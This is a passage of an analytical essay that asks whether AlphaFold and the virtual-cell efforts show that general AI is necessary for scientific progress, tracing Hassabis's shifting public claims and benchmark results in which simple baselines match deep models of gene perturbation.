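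DeepMind also asks whether a problem is worth solving. Hassabis looks for root node problems, whose solutions open whole new branches of research. Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science programme, adds in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026) that he wants problems that scientists broadly agree won't yield to traditional methods within ten years. Protein structure met both criteria. More than three million researchers have used AlphaFold's public database, including for work on malaria and on enzymes that break down plastic. But being a root node doesn't make a problem tractable. Many problems would open up new research if solved, and DeepMind naturally started with one that also had an archive of answers and an established competition.

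### Was the objective free energy?

When Hassabis explains what the clear objective was, he usually mentions physics. At Stanford he described it as "minimizing the free energy in the system", and he gave Manyika the same example of an objective in a natural system. But AlphaFold 2's training minimised the distance between predicted atoms and atoms in experimental structures, not free energy. The system calculates energy only at the very end, to correct impossible bond lengths and clashes, and Jumper and colleagues found that this step didn't make the predictions more accurate. Kohli gives the goal as atomic-level accuracy, which is closer to what the training optimised.

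The two objectives can give different answers. Some proteins fold only around a haem, the iron-containing group that carries oxygen in blood. AlphaFold 2 can predict their folded shapes even though its input doesn't include the haem. A program that minimised the free energy of the chain alone shouldn't find that shape, because the chain doesn't fold into it on its own. AlphaFold finds it because the archive contains similar proteins in their folded form. Jumper and colleagues write that the system produces the structure "most likely to appear as part of a PDB structure".

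Free energy would also provide information that AlphaFold 2 doesn't. *Exploring kinase DFG loop conformational stability with AlphaFold2-RAVE*, a study of proteins that switch shape, points out that a protein in a living body takes on many shapes. Their free energies determine how much time it spends in each. A system trained to match single experimental structures mostly returns only one of these shapes.

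Some evidence still supports Hassabis's description. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, tested whether the network had learned something like an energy function. They used 133 proteins, each with thousands of decoys, which are candidate structures of varying quality. They gave AlphaFold a protein's sequence and one decoy at a time, with no alignment, and ranked the decoys mainly by the network's confidence. The ranking had an average correlation of 0.925 with the decoys' true quality, compared with 0.760 for Rosetta, a well-known energy function designed by scientists. However, AlphaFold predicted these proteins badly without an alignment or a decoy to start from. Roney and Ovchinnikov suggest that the alignment brings the network close to the right shape and that its learned function then guides it the rest of the way.

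They use "energy" to mean a function that is lowest near the true structure, not literal free energy. So physics gave people a reason to expect that each sequence had a definite structure, and the network may have learned a rough substitute for the physics from the structures in the archive.

This matters a great deal for the argument about general AI, because an objective like AlphaFold's is much harder to come by than free energy. Every physical system has a free energy, so if that had been the objective, physics would provide a clear objective for many other problems. AlphaFold's kind of objective requires somebody to measure thousands of right answers and researchers to agree on what counts as close to one, which they haven't yet done for a whole cell. The Protein Data Bank met both the condition about data and the condition about the objective, so the two were not really separate in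 this case.

### A specialised success

AlphaFold 2 can't play Go or read a scientific paper, so its success suggests that specialised systems are enough. Lupas and colleagues wondered whether predicting protein structure had been too hard for the human mind, which is poor at finding complicated patterns among many interacting variables. If so, the problem was a clear case of the "ingenuity gap" in DeepMind's business plan, and a narrow system closed that gap.

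But the system had a lot of help from people. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) points out that people generally give a predictive system its problem, its training data and its measure of success. In AlphaFold's case, people also noticed that the 2018 design had reached its limit, threw it away and thought of a better one. After winning the Nobel Prize, Hassabis said that human ingenuity comes first, in asking the question and developing the hypothesis, and that AI systems "can't do any of that" (Axios, *AI gets its Nobel moment*, 2024).

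AlphaFold could therefore succeed without general AI because biologists and engineers supplied the general intelligence. A defender of the two-step plan can reasonably reply that a general AI would take over their part. There would be more AlphaFolds if finding suitable problems and designing networks for them didn't take scarce experts years. This supports the speed claim for future problems, but it supports the necessity claim much less, since people managed to do the work.

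### Or a by-product of the search for general AI?

The other reading is that AlphaFold only exists because DeepMind was trying to build general AI. In March 2016, on the night walk through Seoul that Kahn describes, Hassabis told David Silver, who had led the AlphaGo team, that they could now solve protein folding. The project began as soon as they got home. The acknowledgements in *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction* (Jumper, 2024) show that Silver's name is on the papers for both versions of AlphaFold. Hassabis started with a small group of generalists, and Jumper told the New Statesman that only he and one other person on a team of about twenty had a "bio background".

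DeepMind's ambition also attracted the money for the work. Alphabet, Google's parent company, covered DeepMind's £470 million loss in 2018. Few university departments could have let twenty people spend years on a single problem, sometimes going months without progress.

The technical inheritance is less impressive. DeepMind's first idea was to use reinforcement learning, as it had for Go. AlphaGo improved largely by playing against itself, but protein folding has no opponent, and the team soon did better with supervised learning, in which a network learns to match inputs to known answers. Jumper now calls the early work on reinforcement learning and energy minimisation a wrong direction, according to TBPN Digest. The main parts of AlphaFold 2 came from elsewhere:

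| Part of AlphaFold 2 | Origin |
|---|---|
| Structures to learn from | Experimental biologists, through the public Protein Data Bank |
| Related sequences, and tools for aligning them | Genome sequencing and bioinformatics |
| Clues from mutations that occur together | Computational biology, from before DeepMind existed |
| A blind test with an agreed score | CASP |
| Training one network all the way from sequence to structure | Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist, had proposed it after the 2018 contest |
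| Attention, a way for a network to weigh some inputs more heavily than others | Research on language, and later on images |
| Filling in hidden letters | Language models |
| Feeding results back in, and retraining on confident predictions | Computer vision |
| Triangle updates and the structure module | The AlphaFold team |

Hassabis sees a deeper connection with Go. He told an audience at the University of Cambridge that all of DeepMind's work, on games and on science, has been about making a search "tractable". In both cases a network learns which possibilities are worth considering. This is true, but it also describes much of machine learning. At Stanford he called AlphaFold a "specialized hybrid system" that uses many of the ideas in general-purpose systems, which is a fair description of the table. Attention is the best example. It became the basis of chatbots, but researchers developed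 it for tasks such as translation. It is more accurate to say that AlphaFold and today's general systems drew on the same earlier research than that AlphaFold came from research on general AI.

The biologists' contribution also cost much more than DeepMind's. At Kahn's figure of $120,000 each, 100,000 structures would cost $12 billion, about 20 times DeepMind's loss for 2018. The real total is uncertain, but Lupas and colleagues also write of "many billions of dollars in public investment". DeepMind couldn't have bought this archive or produced it quickly. But every other team had access to the same archive, and none came close in 2020. DeepMind brought engineering skill, money and people willing to start again after winning.

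Other teams were also improving. Their best predictions in 2020 averaged about 75 on a target of medium difficulty, up ten points from 2018. At that rate they would have reached 90, which Moult considers equivalent to an experiment, in about 2023. That estimate is crude, because the last few points may be harder to gain and the other teams had sped up partly by copying DeepMind's 2018 success. Without DeepMind, reaching 90 might have taken until 2030.

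The by-product reading is therefore a good argument for funding a laboratory like DeepMind, whose search for general AI brought together the people who built AlphaFold. But even if that search saved biologists ten years, DeepMind was still far from general AI when it built AlphaFold, which makes the reading a poor argument for solving intelligence first.

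## How did the developers' statements change after AlphaFold?

After 2020 Hassabis had a better example than anyone of AI solving a great scientific problem, but AlphaFold was a specialised system. In his public statements since then, he has often said "AI" without specifying which kind. This makes the statements hard to classify, because the necessity, sufficiency and speed claims are all about general AI. A promise that AI will speed up medicine, for example, makes none of these claims if it refers to specialised systems.

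### Isomorphic Labs

In November 2021 Hassabis announced Isomorphic Labs, a new Alphabet company that would build on AlphaFold and use AI to discover drugs. He wrote that biology was probably too complex and messy to reduce to a few neat equations, but that AI might describe it as well as mathematics describes physics. The 2010 business plan had also described the world as too complicated for unaided people, and had offered general AI as the answer. Hassabis and Manyika (2024), in *AI will help us understand the very fabric of reality*, described Isomorphic's aim as making drug discovery "faster and less expensive".

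Isomorphic needs several more systems of AlphaFold's quality. Many drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein and change what it does. To design one, a researcher has to know the protein's shape, but also which molecules will attach to it, whether they are toxic and whether they help patients. Hassabis made this point in a conversation with the investor Reid Hoffman, summarised by the Chinese news site 新浪网 in *谷歌AI一号人物哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026). AlphaFold 3, a later version of AlphaFold, predicts how pairs of molecules interact. In February 2026 Isomorphic said that its own system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases of a molecule attaching to a protein, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

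In the Stanford conversation that McDowell published, Hassabis said he hoped to cut drug discovery from years to months, or even weeks, and its cost from billions of dollars to tens of millions or less. Isomorphic could then earn its money from diseases that affect rich countries and seek cures for neglected diseases without needing a return.

Isomorphic is trying to solve part of "everything else" before DeepMind has solved intelligence. WATTBA's *Nobelprijswinnaar Hassabis wil met AI alle ziektes uitbannen* (2026) gives the company's goal as ending all disease, which Hassabis is pursuing with specialised systems. If he succeeds, the claim that general AI is necessary will be false for disease. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a general AI might have failed for the same reasons, such as a lack of data about what drugs do in the body.

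There are few results so far. In January 2025 Hassabis said he hoped to have drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. By October 2026 Isomorphic planned to start its first trial by the end of 2026, and WATTBA reported in late November that it had still not tested a drug on people. Investors nevertheless put $2.1 billion into the company in May and $5 billion in November. The Wall Street Journal's *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs* (2026) attributes such enthusiasm to the technology industry's recent history, which has encouraged people to hope that intractable problems will become solvable as AI models grow more powerful. This hope is close to the sufficiency claim. The money is evidence that investors believe it, but we can learn very little about biology from it.

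### From solving intelligence to the ultimate tool

In its last years as a separate laboratory, DeepMind usually described its mission as solving intelligence to advance science and benefit humanity, which dropped "everything else" but still put intelligence first. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. In November 2026 Google DeepMind said on its website that AI, "and ultimately artificial general intelligence", had the potential to drive one of the greatest transformations in history. It also described its work in almost the reverse order, saying that by solving hard scientific and engineering problems, its staff hoped to create technologies that could "advance science, transform work, serve diverse communities". Neither statement implies that general AI should come first.

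Much of the website's wording probably dates from soon after the merger. The site still listed Hassabis as chief executive, a post he had left in August, and the chatbot Bard as an experiment, although Google renamed Bard in early 2024.

Hassabis and Manyika, who is also a Google executive, were more explicit in their November 2024 essay. They wrote that DeepMind's founders set out to build general AI, which could then help people understand the world and solve "some of society's greatest challenges". This is the same two-step plan, but limited to some problems instead of everything. They defined general AI as a system that can perform "almost any cognitive task at a human level", which is a lower standard than Hassabis's usual one because it allows exceptions.

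In the same essay, Hassabis and Manyika wrote that new tools and approaches would "almost certainly be needed" to answer the deepest questions, about time, consciousness and the fabric of reality. This is close to a claim that AI is necessary, but they called AI only "one such tool" and didn't say it would have to be general.

None of the successes they listed came from a general AI. Besides AlphaFold, the list included controlling the plasma in a fusion reactor, finding faster ways to multiply matrices, and Flood Hub, a service that warns of river floods up to seven days ahead in more than 80 countries. They wrote that AlphaGo's victory in 2016 had convinced them that their methods were ready for open problems in science. By their own account, then, DeepMind started using AI to solve other problems long before it had solved intelligence.

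Hassabis's Nobel lecture a month later, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, fits the same pattern. In it he gave three conditions for choosing problems that suit existing methods, so they are advice on getting results before general AI arrives.

### The end of all disease

The biggest promises came in 2025. In *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI’s Endgame*, a TIME profile, Perrigo (2025) reports Hassabis as saying that if people create general AI, all human diseases will be eliminated, energy will be free and produce no carbon, and nations will stop fighting over scarce resources. This is about as strong as a claim that general AI would be enough to solve these problems can be, but the wording is Perrigo's. In the sentence Perrigo quotes, Hassabis says only that some of society's biggest problems, such as climate and disease, "will be helped by AI solutions", which would be true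 even if AI helped only slightly.

In the same month, while explaining on the American television programme 60 Minutes how AI could shorten drug design, Hassabis said that AI might help to cure all disease, perhaps within the next decade or so. He also told Perrigo that general AI was five to ten years away. If both forecasts were right, general AI would arrive with at most about five years left to cure all disease, and possibly none, so specialised systems would have to do much of the work.

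Perrigo writes that people in the AI industry regard AlphaFold as "almost hopelessly narrow", because it has no understanding of the wider world and can't carry out research. These limits are a good reason to want a more general system as well, but they are unlikely to bother a biologist who needs a protein's structure.

Hassabis also said that he would be very worried about society if he didn't know that something as transformative as AI was coming, and he said nearly the same at Stanford a year later. This is probably the closest he has come since AlphaFold to the business plan's "ingenuity gap". But he was again speaking of AI broadly rather than general AI, so a listener who shares his worry could respond by building many specialised systems.

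Early in 2026 Hassabis made two predictions that are hard to reconcile. Fortune (2026) reported that he expected a "new golden era of discovery" in 10 or 15 years, with cures for major diseases and new materials for fusion or solar power. In the interview with Manyika from the same winter, he thought scientists should regard AI as a tool "for the next decade or so", using it for number crunching, pattern matching and low-level coding while people supplied the hypotheses. After that, he thought, it might become more like a collaborator.

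But in January 2026 he told an audience in Davos that general AI was five to ten years away. By his definition, it would be able to come up with hypotheses itself, so scientists would have little reason to limit it to number crunching until the decade was over. Perhaps he expected general AI to arrive late in that period. He may also mean two things by "tool". At Stanford he recommended building the first general systems as "intelligent tools", and he told Hoffman that people should be able to correct and stop them. A tool in this sense can be as clever as a scientist, as long as people stay in charge of it.

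### A CERN for AI

At Stanford, university president Jonathan Levin asked Hassabis whether laboratories competing so fiercely could still regulate themselves. Hassabis replied that he had not wanted this environment. Given the choice, he would have built general AI in a research facility, perhaps one like CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund jointly. The best researchers would have criticised one another's ideas, tested them rigorously and understood each step they took. He said general AI would then have arrived "maybe 10 years later".

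He thought the public would have benefited in the meantime, because researchers would "break off bits of that and use it for specialized systems", such as more AlphaFolds, and cure diseases with them. He said this had been his vision, and that DeepMind had been doing it until chatbots changed the situation.

Hassabis has argued for building general AI longer than anyone else, but he no longer claims that it is necessary for many of the benefits people expect from it, including a good deal of medicine. If researchers can cure a disease with specialised systems during the ten extra years, they don't need general AI to cure it. Hassabis didn't list the diseases he had in mind, and he may be too optimistic about them.

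The remark also puts pressure on the speed claim. Suppose that general AI would bring a fixed amount of medical benefit each year, and that specialised systems would bring a share *s* of it. A ten-year delay then costs

10 × (1 − *s*) years of general AI's benefit.

If *s* is 0, specialised systems achieve nothing and the delay means losing all ten years of benefit. About 60 million people die every year, most of them from disease, so anyone who thinks that only general AI would help, and that it would quickly end all disease, must expect hundreds of millions of people to die because of such a delay. If *s* is 0.8, the delay means losing two years of benefit. Hassabis gave no figure for *s*, but to accept the delay as readily as he did, he must think either that *s* is fairly high or that taking more care would prevent something terrible.

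Hassabis still wants general AI and still expects it to do a great deal once it exists, so the original argument's sufficiency claim is unchanged. The necessity claim could also still be true of questions such as the nature of time. Nobody has proposed a specialised system for that question, which has no set of known answers to train one on and no agreed way to score its answers.

The phrase "break off bits" also suggests that the specialised systems would come out of research on general AI. The research might then be necessary even if a finished general AI was not. AlphaFold is weak support for this, because its people and money came from the search for general AI much more than its methods did.

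Hassabis's account of his original vision is only partly convincing. It fits DeepMind's decision to start AlphaFold in 2016, when general AI was a distant hope. But that same year he spoke of a "meta-solution to any problem", which fits his account less well because it would leave little reason to solve problems one by one beforehand. He may remember his plan as closer to what eventually worked, as people often do.

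Hassabis complained at Stanford that the field had too few clear benefits to show. "There should be 20 AlphaFolds," he said, and he wanted the industry to stop talking about curing cancer in the hypothetical and "actually cure cancer". One possible reason DeepMind hasn't produced more AlphaFolds is that the people, money and computing power went to chatbots. If so, a research effort like CERN might have produced the other 19. Another is that few problems resemble protein structure prediction, which had decades of data and an agreed test. In that case, ten years of specialised systems would have brought much less than he imagines. Google DeepMind kept building specialised systems during the chatbot boom, including ones for weather and DNA, and Hassabis still thinks the field has too few successes on AlphaFold's scale, so the second explanation is probably at least partly right.

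In the same conversation he said that the company might go back to using the original mission statement unchanged. This is compatible with the CERN remark if the slogan describes the company's priorities, with general AI as the main project and specialised systems as useful things to make on the way. The two conflict if "step one" and "step two" are read as an order of work. Setting priorities this way is a sensible way to run a laboratory, but it is a different argument from the one Hassabis pitched in 2010.

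The CERN remark also doesn't mean that Hassabis wants to slow down on his own. He described a race between companies, which is close to life or death for them, and another between the United States and China. He compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better by cooperating. A company that spends longer on safety loses ground to one that doesn't. Hassabis can therefore believe that many cures don't need general AI and still build it as fast as possible, but his reason for hurrying is then the race rather than the cures.

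### The slogan returns

In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. ANI's *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026) quotes him as saying that general AI was "close at hand". The next month Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute. Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026) describes it as a place to ask what comes after general AI, including questions about safety and how to give everyone a stake in the growth it brings.

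In October, Hassabis returned to the slogan, telling the Wall Street Journal, "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, solve everything else," according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. He would like to use general AI on physics first, working with it and some great human scientists on the next level of the subject. On curing cancer, he saw "hard things, but not impossible things". Taken literally, the slogan is the old claim that solving intelligence is enough to solve everything else, without any of the qualifications he had made at Stanford. His choice of physics is still consistent with those qualifications, since physics has more of the questions that specialised systems are unlikely to answer.

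His new forecast matters more to the argument than the slogan does. He now expected general AI in two or three years, whereas he had said five to ten years in January and around 2030, give or take a year, at Stanford. If general AI arrives in 2029, it could solve a problem before a specialised project that needs until 2036, so waiting would start to make sense for some problems. This makes the speed claim more plausible than at any time since DeepMind's founding, but the claim then depends on a forecast that shortened by several years between January and October and could lengthen again.

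In November, speaking to Hoffman, he was more cautious about how to get there. Sina reports that he worried that if AI systems improve themselves without human review, development might run out of control and produce an intelligence that people can't understand. Such self-improvement works best in mathematics, code and games because a computer can check the results, which is much less true in biology.

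### OpenAI and Anthropic

Leaders of the two main rival companies have promised cures more directly from general systems. In January 2025, at the White House announcement of Stargate, a plan to build very large data centres, Altman said that AI would lead to diseases being cured at an unprecedented rate. That September he wrote in a blog post, *Abundant Intelligence*, that ten gigawatts of computing power might be enough for AI to work out how to cure cancer. This tentative claim treats cancer mainly as a problem of having enough computers.

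OpenAI's definition of general AI makes the promise harder to rely on. Perrigo explains that OpenAI means a technology that can perform most economically valuable tasks better than people. A system might meet that definition by doing office work and programming, yet be no use in a cancer laboratory.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most precise promise of the three. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicted that powerful AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years, a speed-up of about ten times. This is the speed claim proper, because he meant an AI that does the whole of a biologist's job, including designing experiments, rather than one that only analyses data. He also discussed what might slow progress, including slow experiments and clinical trials. Unlike Hassabis at Stanford, neither Amodei nor Altman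 offered specialised systems in these statements as another way to get the cures.

### What changed besides the argument

The table sets Hassabis's statements, and those of his companies, beside the claims they make.

| Date | Statement | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2016 | Solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else | Sufficiency, at times close to necessity |
| November 2021 | Isomorphic Labs will rebuild drug discovery around AI | None of the three, since specialised systems do the work |
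| After the 2023 merger, and still in 2026 | AI, and ultimately general AI, could transform the world | Weak sufficiency |
| November 2024 | General AI could help solve some of society's greatest challenges | Weak sufficiency |
| December 2024 | AI suits problems that meet three conditions | None of the three |
| April 2025 | All disease will end if people create general AI | Strong sufficiency, in Perrigo's paraphrase |
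| Early 2026 | AI tools will make scientists ten or a hundred times more efficient | Faster science, without general AI |
| June 2026 | Specialised systems could cure diseases while general AI took ten years longer | Rejects necessity for many benefits |
| October 2026 | Solve intelligence, then solve everything else | Sufficiency |

Hassabis's claims varied from one occasion to the next even before AlphaFold, and they have not grown steadily weaker or stronger. The new idea is that people can solve much of "everything else" without fully solving intelligence, and AlphaFold is a good reason to believe it. Other changes in what he says have more to do with his position than with evidence about science.

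Hassabis's audience has also changed. In 2010 he was talking to a handful of investors and to enthusiasts for the singularity. At Stanford, Levin told him that surveys showed very negative views of AI in the United States. Hassabis thought the public was right to be concerned, and said that the industry had to demonstrate benefits in health and science, which he called "unequivocal goods". Cures have become part of the industry's answer to people who worry about their jobs and privacy. This gives companies another reason to mention cures often, though it doesn't make the cures any less likely.

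The success of chatbots, which Hassabis called probably his only scientific surprise in 15 years, changed the competition. Once a system could learn so much from language alone, companies could pursue general AI with engineering and money, and Google's search business was at risk. "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will," Hassabis told Fortune in *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma*. He left the chief executive's post in August, and *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) linked the restructuring to delayed models and a string of departures. These pressures are all unrelated to how hard it is to cure a disease.

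The products changed too. By August 2026 more than 950 million people a month were using Google's chatbot app, Gemini. Perrigo writes that building general AI takes hundreds of billions of dollars, and that the financial reward lies in automating much of the labour in a world economy of more than $100 trillion. This may help explain why Hassabis's "everything else" now includes productivity. Including productivity makes general AI easier to fund, but it isn't evidence that a system that writes emails and code will also understand how a cell works.

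If specialised systems can deliver many of the cures, the scientific case for general AI depends on the problems they can't solve. Hassabis has not said which problems those are. He has wanted a virtual cell for more than 20 years, and a cell is far more complex than the shape of a protein. Yet when he described to Manyika how to build a virtual cell, he started from AlphaFold and proposed a series of increasingly large models, and did not mention general AI.

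## Does modelling a whole cell need general AI?

A virtual cell is a computer model that predicts how a living cell responds to changes accurately enough for researchers to run some experiments on the model instead. In his interview with Manyika, Hassabis hoped that such experiments might be orders of magnitude faster than laboratory work, and that laboratories would then be used to check results rather than to explore. For 30 years he has discussed virtual cells with Paul Nurse, a geneticist who won a Nobel Prize for work on how cells control their division. "We haven't got very far, but we will do soon," Nurse said on stage with Hassabis at the Royal Society in June 2026, according to a transcript, *AI and science with Demis Hassabis* (2026).

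Hassabis would build up to a virtual cell through a series of models, starting with AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3. AlphaFold 3 models molecules only in pairs, but in a cell one interaction sets off others, often among more than two molecules. The next model might therefore cover a pathway, a chain of interactions that does one job, such as getting energy from sugar. After that he would try a yeast cell, because it is simple and is a complete organism. He might then simulate one compartment of a cell from a more complex organism, and eventually a whole organism. Each model could be a specialised system, as AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 are.

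### The argument from missing objectives

AlphaFold could learn from the Protein Data Bank, where a right answer is a list of atomic positions. For larger systems such as a whole cell, it is less clear what a right answer would be. One biologist might want a yeast model to predict how fast the cell grows, another how much it makes of each protein, and another which genes it can live without. A model could predict one of these well and be useless for the others. The data come from experiments that measured different things in different ways, and there is no reliable simulator to fill the gaps. Modelling a cell therefore doesn't meet the conditions that protein folding met.

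No leading developer appears to have said outright that a virtual cell needs general AI. The case for that view is a reconstruction from what Hassabis and others say about science in general, and it runs roughly like this:

1. To model a cell, someone has to choose the question, decide what counts as a good answer, combine unlike kinds of evidence and pick the next experiment.
2. No fixed objective covers this work, because part of the work is setting the objective and changing it when it turns out to be wrong.
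3. A specialised system can only pursue an objective that someone has given it.
4. The work therefore needs general intelligence, which so far only people have.
5. A cell is too complicated for people to do all of this work themselves.
6. So modelling a cell needs general AI.

A model might predict that switching off a certain gene will stop a tumour cell from dividing, but in the laboratory the cell keeps dividing and swells to twice its size. The model may be wrong, or the gene may still have been partly active. Or perhaps size was also worth predicting, in which case the researchers have to change what they have the model predict. They can't use an error score to decide between these possibilities, because the score itself may measure the wrong thing.

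Several scientists have made points that support the early steps. Hassabis told Manyika that asking the right question is the hardest part of science, and at the Royal Society he repeated his view that current AI systems can't do it. Nurse said there that much biological data isn't collected in a uniform way, and that biologists need methods for connecting the different types. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence* that scientific AI systems generally start, as AlphaFold did, from a task and a measure of success that people have chosen.

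Step 3 is weaker than it looks, because people can often turn part of the work into a smaller problem with its own objective. In 2009 Ross King and his colleagues described Adam, a laboratory robot that formed hypotheses about which yeast genes encode certain enzymes, then chose and ran experiments to test them. Adam was a narrow system. It could pick the next experiment because its builders had given it a model of yeast metabolism and a clear question.

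The argument depends most on step 5. Critics can accept the first four steps and still conclude that biologists should go on supplying the general intelligence, as they did for AlphaFold, while specialised systems do the calculating. Yao and colleagues themselves propose something closer to this than to a single general AI. Their system, BLAZE, coordinates a group of AI agents with different roles, starts from a question a person has set and leaves important decisions to people. To justify general AI, a defender has to show that human scientists can't do their share of the work for something as complicated as a cell, or would take far too long.

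### Cells that people have simulated in detail

People have already modelled whole cells, though only very simple ones. In 2012 Jonathan Karr, Markus Covert and their colleagues published a simulation of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with 525 genes. Yeast has about 6,000, and people have about 20,000 that encode proteins. The team divided the cell's life into 28 processes and modelled each with the mathematics that suited it. For metabolism, they assumed that the cell arranges its chemical reactions to grow as fast as its food allows. They modelled the breakdown of RNA, the short-lived copies of genes that a cell makes to build proteins, as random events. Each process ran separately for one simulated second and then updated a shared description of the cell, from which all the processes started the next second.

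The model needed more than 1,900 measured quantities, which the team took from over 900 publications. Karr and colleagues decided, without general AI, which measurements to trust and when to borrow a number from another species. Proponents of building general AI argue that no fixed objective can cover this kind of work.

To test the model, they disabled each gene in turn and checked whether the simulated cell could still grow and divide. The results agreed with laboratory experiments for 79% of genes. Guessing that every gene was essential would have scored about as well. John Glass and colleagues had estimated in 2006 that the bacterium can't live without 382 of its 482 protein-coding genes, which is also 79%, though the two figures don't cover exactly the same genes. Unlike that guess, the model correctly predicted that the cell could spare some genes, and it did so more often than chance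 would explain.

The model had no general intelligence, but even its errors helped researchers choose the next experiment. In 2013 Jayodita Sanghvi and colleagues compared the growth rates of real mutants with the simulated ones. Where the rates differed, they used the model to work out which enzymes probably ran at a different speed from the one in the program, then confirmed some of these predictions in the laboratory.

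Progress since then has been mostly in detail rather than size. In 2022 Zane Thornburg, Zaida Luthey-Schulten and their colleagues simulated JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium whose genome the J. Craig Venter Institute had cut down to 493 genes. They combined its chemistry with images of real cells, which showed where the protein-making machinery sits. By 2026 the group could simulate the cell in three dimensions through its whole cycle of about 100 minutes, as it copied its chromosome and divided. The simulated cells doubled at about the right speed. In 2020 Covert's group had also published a model of the much larger bacterium *E. coli*, which covered 43% of its well-understood genes.

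These simulations are evidence against the claim that modelling the simplest cells requires general AI. But a defender could reasonably argue that general AI would speed up the work, since after more than a decade of expert effort the most complete models still cover bacteria with about 500 genes. An AI that could read and reconcile every paper on yeast would presumably assemble a model much faster. However, some of the necessary biology may not have been discovered yet. When the Venter Institute made the first version of its minimal cell in 2016, biologists didn't know what 149 of its 473 genes did, even though most of those 149 were essential to the cell or to its healthy growth.

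### Predicting what happens when a gene is switched off

Most AI researchers who work on virtual cells train a network on examples of how cells respond, rather than assembling a cell from its parts. The usual task, called perturbation prediction, is to predict how a cell's gene activity changes when an experimenter switches off a gene or adds a drug. Biologists collect the examples with a technique called Perturb-seq. They use CRISPR, a tool for targeting particular genes, to alter different genes in different cells, then count each cell's RNA molecules to see how active its genes are.

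This task has an objective, since a computer can compare predicted activity with measured activity. Several groups trained foundation models for it, which are large networks that learn from broad data before researchers adapt them to particular jobs. Here the data were the RNA counts of millions of cells. The groups hoped the models would learn how genes relate to one another in general, much as language models learn from text.

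Early results looked good. In *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, Roohani, Huang and Leskovec tested a deep learning model on single genes whose effects it had not seen. It beat an older deep learning model and two simple rules, one of which predicted that nothing would change. They didn't compare it with predicting the average effect of all the genes in the training data, which turned out to be much harder to beat.

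Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other deep learning models with deliberately crude methods. Their first test used an experiment on leukaemia cells in which biologists had turned up 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and then predicted the other half. The crude method simply added the two single effects:

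predicted(A and B) = measured(A) + measured(B) − control

Each term is a gene's activity on a logarithmic scale, and the control is that gene's activity in untouched cells. If turning up A raises the activity by 2 and turning up B raises it by 1, the method predicts a rise of 3 for both together. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this method.

Adding two genes' separate effects can't predict when the genes will interact to produce a surprising result, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues examined these interactions separately. They found 5,035 among about 124,000 possible ones. None of the models identified them better than a rule that always predicted no change. The models rarely predicted that two genes would strengthen each other's effect, and when they did, they were usually wrong.

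The second test was to predict the effects of altering single genes that had not been altered in the training data. None of the models consistently beat simply predicting the average effect of the genes in the training data. A simple linear model trained on perturbation experiments in a different cell line did consistently better. Training on huge collections of unperturbed cells helped only slightly. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, but they asked the models' developers to check their code, so careless use of the models is unlikely to explain the results.

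Other groups found much the same. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) of Pfizer reported in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that their simple method did better than the leading deep learning models. Viñas Torné and colleagues found in *Systema* that simple averages performed about as well as three established models on data from ten experiments. As late as July 2026, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported a similar result on four datasets for a related task, predicting how a new group of cells responds to a known stimulus.

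The average is hard to beat because many perturbations do similar things to a cell. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) uses a measure of this similarity called systematic variation:

systematic variation = average over all p of cos(δ(p), δ̄)

- p is one perturbation, such as switching off a particular gene.
- δ(p) is the list of changes that p causes in the activity of every gene, compared with untouched cells.
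- δ̄ is the average of these lists over all the perturbations.
- cos is the cosine similarity of two lists. It is 1 if they have the same pattern, whatever its size, and 0 if their patterns are unrelated.

When the result is close to 1, the average response predicts most of what any single perturbation will do, so a model can get a low error without learning anything about the perturbed gene.

These results show that specialised systems had not solved even this small part of the virtual cell by 2025. They don't rule out a specialised solution, since protein structure prediction was also stuck for years before AlphaFold. But broader methods had no advantage here, as a linear equation did at least as well as foundation models, which come closer to a general system for biology.

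### Do the metrics hide progress?

Some researchers replied that the models were better than the tests suggested. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, lists several newer comparisons whose metrics favour foundation models, and concludes that "the jury is still out". An invented example shows how such a dispute can arise. An experimenter switches off gene X in some cells and gene Y in others, and measures how three other genes change. Two models predict the results.

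| | Gene X off | Gene Y off |
|---|---|---|
| Measured changes | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Model A | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Model B | 6, 3, 0 | 0, 3, 6 |

One reasonable metric is the mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and measured values. For gene X, model A is off by 1, 0 and 1, an average of about 0.67, while model B is off by 4, 2 and 0, an average of 2. Each model's errors are the same for gene Y, so model A is much more accurate by this metric.

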